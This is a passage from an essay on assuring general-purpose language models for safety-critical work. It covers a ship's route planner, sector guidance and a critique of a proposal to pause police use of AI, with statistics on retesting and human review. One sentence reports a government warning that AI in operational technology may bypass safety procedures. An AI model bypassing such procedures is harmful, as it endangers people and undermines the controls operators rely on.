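The company can ask for a pinned version, which the developer agrees to keep unchanged. This keeps the evidence valid for a while, but developers eventually retire old versions of the models they host. They may also change the filters around a pinned model, and a new filter could block a harmless request for a route past a naval base. Downloading an open-weight model avoids both problems but leaves the company responsible for security. An unchanged model can still become outdated, for example when the authorities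 start writing their notices in a new format.

Retesting replaces the lost evidence. Suppose the old version proposed a dangerous plan for 1% of test voyages, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% in the new version. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, it needs about 2,300 test voyages per version. The checker can assess most of these plans overnight at little cost. Finding the mistakes it cannot recognise costs more because navigators have to review the plans, so the company may be tempted to test only for mistakes the checker can catch.

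In a pre-agreed change plan, the company and its regulator settle which changes are allowed, which tests a new version must pass, and when to return to the old one. The FDA's advance approval of changes to AI devices is one example. The company can specify the results it requires without knowing what the developer will change. This works for routine updates, but if the new version can also send messages to other ships, the old tests will not cover the new hazards, and the plan should require a new hazard analysis.

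### What the guidance for different industries allows

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside it, mainly for models that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also treats systems that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning. Neither document sets out a way to approve a general-purpose language model for a critical function. Habli and colleagues describe a design from aviation research that could make approval easier, in which a monitor watches the AI component and switches to a simpler, conventional one when performance falls below a threshold. They warn that the monitor may have nothing to check an image classifier's answers against during a flight.

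For road vehicles, the international specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, explains how to derive an AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and how to argue that the component meets them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the choice of technology open. In principle a carmaker could use a general-purpose model under either, but it would need the same evidence that the shipping company struggles to get. A model that only explains the car's decisions to passengers would be much easier to justify than one that steers.

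The most direct advice concerns operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It accepts that AI can improve efficiency and decisions, but warns that models of a process may drift over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures. It advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. A waterworks could still let a model suggest a maintenance schedule, much as the ship's planner suggests a route and leaves the safety decision to the checker.

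The International Maritime Organization released a code for autonomous ships in 2026. A shipping company will also need approval from the maritime authority of the country whose flag its ship flies, and that authority will probably have little experience with language models.

### An argument from policing

The shipping company did a great deal of safety work, but nothing about the language model required it. The company could have skipped that work and connected the model to the autopilot in an afternoon. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that being able to skip such work is the central danger of general-purpose AI in public services, using policing as its main case.

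Suppose a police force wants a narrow tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend. To build one, it has to define reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes and measure the tool's errors. It can then compare those errors between ethnic groups, vary the inputs to see which ones affect the score, and say what the score contributed to an officer's decision. This process forced developers to deal with accuracy, bias, explanation and responsibility, whether or not they thought of it as safety work. The expense also kept the number of tools low enough for outsiders to examine them. Relins and Birks do not claim that these constraints made narrow tools safe, and they cite research on biased ones.

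With a general-purpose model, the force can write a prompt and get a plausible answer at once, so it can skip all these questions, perhaps without even noticing them. The questions are also harder to answer. A case summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every fact in it is correct. Bias may appear in the choice of words, as when one group's behaviour is called "aggressive" and another's "distressed". The reasons the model gives for an answer may not be the ones that determined it. And because each new use requires only a prompt, uses can multiply faster than anyone can examine them.

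This argument explains very well why unassured uses spread, but it is less convincing about what deployers can do. A regulator can legally require deployers to answer the questions that people once had to answer when building a narrow tool, for example by requiring a safety case. Relins and Birks reply that experts have no agreed criteria or established methods to apply to general-purpose AI. That is largely true of a case summary, but a ship's plan has definite criteria, such as a metre of water under the hull. The difficulty comes partly from the task, although they attribute it almost entirely to the technology.

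They also want rules to treat every system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose AI, however narrow the product. This is sensible as a warning, because the model still makes the same kinds of errors when a supplier gives it a new name and a simple screen. But the system around the model can limit the effects of those errors. The ship's planner may misread a notice as easily as any chatbot, but it can't send the ship outside the approved waters.

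### Does human review save any work?

Most police guidance relies on a person checking the AI's output. Relins and Birks think this works for a risk score, because the officer adds knowledge of the case that the tool lacks. But when a model writes the whole analysis, the officer can find its mistakes only by redoing it. This uses up the time the model was supposed to save, but a quicker review would not make the output safe.

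Whether this is right depends on how long a check takes. If the task takes T minutes by hand, a check takes c minutes, and a person has to redo a share p of the outputs, then

time saved per task = T − (c + p × T).

Suppose a navigator needs 60 minutes to plan a voyage and 10 to check a model's plan on the chart, and has to redo one plan in ten. The model saves an average of 60 − (10 + 6) = 44 minutes per plan. An officer might also need 60 minutes to summarise a file, but 50 to check a model's summary, because finding an omission means reading the whole file. If the officer has to redo one summary in five, using the model takes an average of 2 minutes longer than working without it.

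Police work includes tasks of both kinds. An officer can quickly check each entry in a list of vehicle registrations against the statements it came from. The football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police would have been just as easy to check. Reviewers can generally check what a model has written much faster than they can find what it has left out, so Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for summaries.

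Checks that are easy to run have limits too. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study of programming tasks that were chosen because automatic tests could judge success. Programs that passed the tests were often still unfit for use. Similarly, a voyage plan could pass every check and still take the ship through a sailing race.

Evidence suggests that human reviewers miss errors even in simple outputs. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Each suggestion was a single category. Relins and Birks expect people to oversee such bounded outputs well, so they may be too optimistic about human review of narrow tools.

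People also persist with mistaken beliefs when better information is available. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the 1989 crash of a British Midland airliner at Kegworth, which killed 47 people. One engine had failed, and several instruments showed which one. The pilots shut down the other because they associated smoke in the cabin with that side, which would have been correct on an earlier version of the aircraft.

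Fluent writing may further weaken human review. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The shipping company should therefore show its staff the chart and the checker's results before the model's explanation. It could also plant a few faulty plans and measure how many the staff catch. If they miss half, the company can claim in its safety case only that human review removes about half of the dangerous plans that reach it, and perhaps fewer if real mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones.

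### A pause or a trial

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool where one is practical and record their reasons when they do not use one. They also recommend pausing all operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there are methods and findings for specific police tasks. An independent body would produce this evidence, decide when it is sufficient, and withdraw permission when a model changes. They admit that no country has such a body, although Britain has recently set up a national centre for AI in policing.

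Their best argument for a pause is that once a force has reorganised its work around a model and promised savings to the government, it will find it hard to stop using it, whatever later tests show. They also doubt that separating high-stakes from low-stakes uses would help, because a routine incident summary, for example, becomes high-stakes when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection.

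But the pause conflicts with their argument that each deployment has to generate its own evidence "under operational conditions", because findings from one setting transfer poorly to the next. A force cannot get operational evidence about a model it never uses.

Supervised trials resolve part of this conflict. A force could first run the model on closed cases, then on current cases alongside officers who don't see its results, and compare its output with theirs. Neither step uses the model operationally, so both fit within the pause. The disagreement is about the next step, in which some officers act on the model's output. A careful trial would choose those officers at random, have a colleague do the full analysis separately, and decide in advance when to stop. It would save no time while it lasted, and a force under pressure to save money might call its rollout a trial and leave out the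 separate analysis.

The amount of testing needed is another reason to use a national body. To show that serious omissions probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 summaries, a trial needs about 3,000 summaries in a row without one, by the 3/n rule for error-free tests. If each comparison takes an hour, that is nearly two years' work for one officer. A national body could do this for several tasks and repeat it for new versions, but it would be wasteful for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales to do it alone. The body would still need cases from several forces, because officers write their reports in different ways.

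A complete pause also has drawbacks. Like any chatbot ban, it may lead staff to hide their chatbot use, and it would delay uses that are easy to check, such as extracting registrations from statements. Forces could reasonably start supervised trials of those uses now, as long as the output goes only to the officer who can check it. They have a much stronger reason to wait until the tests on closed cases are complete for summaries that influence an arrest or a child's protection, where the worst error is often an omission.
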